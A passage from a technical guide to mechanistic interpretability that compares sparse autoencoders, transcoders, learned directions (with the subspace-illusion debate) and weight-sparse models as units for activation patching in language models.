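The vector f has many more entries than h, and the second term keeps most of them at zero. Each nonzero entry marks an active feature, whose direction is the matching column of W_dec. To patch feature j, a researcher multiplies the change in its activation by its direction and adds the result to h, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

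That error is the main drawback. Sharkey and colleagues report that when reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of its compute. In GPT-2 Small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% if the SAE was trained on the task's own data and by 40% if it was trained on general text. A larger SAE makes smaller errors, but it takes more compute, and in the extreme it would have a separate feature for every example. The features also depend on the training text. For instance, SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack the good features for refusing harmful requests that SAEs trained on chats have.

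SAEs also leave the MLP block unexplained. Nanda and colleagues did not try SAEs on the athletes, but they expected one to find features such as "first name is Michael" and "plays basketball". Each feature is a combination of many neurons, so explaining how the block turns the first feature into the second would still require tracing all those neurons.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the block's input x, and its training target is the block's output:

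z = max(0, W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ·(sum of the entries of z)

The result is a wider MLP with few units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda show in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a unit's contribution to a later unit is calculated the same way as a neuron's, by multiplying its activation by a dot product of weights.

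The dot product is the same for every prompt, so it describes the connection in general. But when SAE features sit on either side of an MLP block, the strength of a connection depends on which neurons are active. A patch might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would activate it on another.

Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder units and 50 random SAE units from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the SAE units, a difference too small to favour either. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did when few units were active.

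A researcher who uses a transcoder is studying a replacement for the MLP block, and the replacement can produce the same outputs by different steps. A transcoder trained on ordinary text may also approximate the block badly on a patched activation. A circuit found in the transcoder therefore needs testing in the original model, for example by subtracting a unit's contribution from the residual stream.

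In a cross-layer transcoder, one unit can write to the outputs of its own MLP block and several later ones. This suits a behaviour that several blocks build up together, such as recalling the athletes' sports, because one unit can represent the whole sequence of steps. But it can also hide real intermediate steps. Ablating the paths between MLP blocks in Pythia showed that such steps matter, and a unit that writes directly from layer 2 to layer 6 would leave them out.

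### Learned directions and the subspace illusion

Sometimes the researcher already knows which variable to look for, such as whether a subject is plural. Distributed alignment search learns a direction for it. With v for a direction of length 1, the patch is

h patched = h corrupted + (v · h clean − v · h corrupted)·v

If v points along one neuron, this is an ordinary neuron patch. Otherwise the patch changes many neurons at once, in fixed proportions. Gradient descent adjusts v until the patched model behaves as if the variable had taken its value from the other prompt. The method can also learn several directions together.

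Its price is that the search can find a direction the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with three hidden units and an input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + h_3 = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching the direction halfway between the first two units from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run because the patch uses variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, not because it has found where the model stores x.

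MLP blocks offer a lot of room for this. GPT-2 Small's blocks have 3,072 neurons and write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the "John and Mary" task, using the MLP block of layer 8, to which earlier work had given no significant role. They learned a direction for which name comes first and measured how far each patch lowered the logit difference. A fall of 100% brings it to zero, and a larger fall makes the model prefer the wrong name:

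| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP block has a large effect, although patching the whole block has almost none. Most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output is removed. The result for the residual stream is more trustworthy because a second direction supports it. Makelov and colleagues calculated this second direction from what the name mover heads read, without training it on the model's answers, and patching along it lowered the logit difference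 by 111.5%.

They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit like those ROME makes. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant route, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing shows little effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along disconnected dimensions, so a faithful direction may include some of them. In the three-unit example, everyone agrees that the third unit's direction is the faithful one. When Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the patch changed the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject that direction.

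That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. A patch along a direction needs a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the correct output of 5. But the illusory direction then gives 5 as well, because only one direction in the example can affect the output, and every direction looks the same once its disconnected part is removed. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works, so the evidence has to come from real models.

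Wu and colleagues also object that a direction which changes only 4.2% of answers is a failed search rather than an illusion, and report about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often carry the same signal, so a component that removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The first row of the table is the more useful warning for someone tracing a behaviour. When a direction has a much larger effect than the whole block, either the block contains effects that normally cancel or the patch has created a new effect. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components.

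### Models with sparse weights

Another option is to change the model instead of the unit of analysis. In a weight-sparse transformer, training keeps most weights at exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over 1,000 neurons uses up scarce connections, so training pushes the model towards using fewer neurons. Ordinary neuron patching works on such a model, with far fewer connections to test.

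Sharkey and colleagues describe two general ways to make a model's weights sparse. One penalises nonzero weights during training, and the other removes the smallest weights from a trained model and fine-tunes the rest, which can avoid training a new model from scratch. Sparse weights may make the model worse at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts at the related goal of sparse, interpretable activations have reduced performance without eliminating superposition. A circuit found in a sparse model is only a hypothesis about an ordinary model, which may produce the same behaviour differently.

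### Choosing a unit

Neurons are the best starting point because patching them acts on the model itself, with no reconstruction error and nothing to train. They are worth keeping if a set small enough to examine recovers most of what the layer recovers on new prompts. The best evidence for this comes from the agreement circuits in Llama, where neurons did about as well as SAE features, but each behaviour needs its own test.

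If a few neurons do not carry the behaviour and the variable is known in advance, a learned direction in the residual stream is usually the next thing to try. This worked for name position in GPT-2 Small, and Yao and colleagues found a single direction that carries grammatical number in Pythia-1B. A direction inside an MLP block needs the extra checks that exposed the illusion. If the variable is not known, SAE features can suggest candidates. Transcoders are better for studying how an MLP block turns one concept into another, though the evidence for them comes mostly from small models.

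To understand how a model recalls unrelated facts, it may be better to stop at the layers and study the vector they produce. This is the least certain part of the rule, because it rests on one unsuccessful project about athletes. Nanda has since called its results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, including transcoders.
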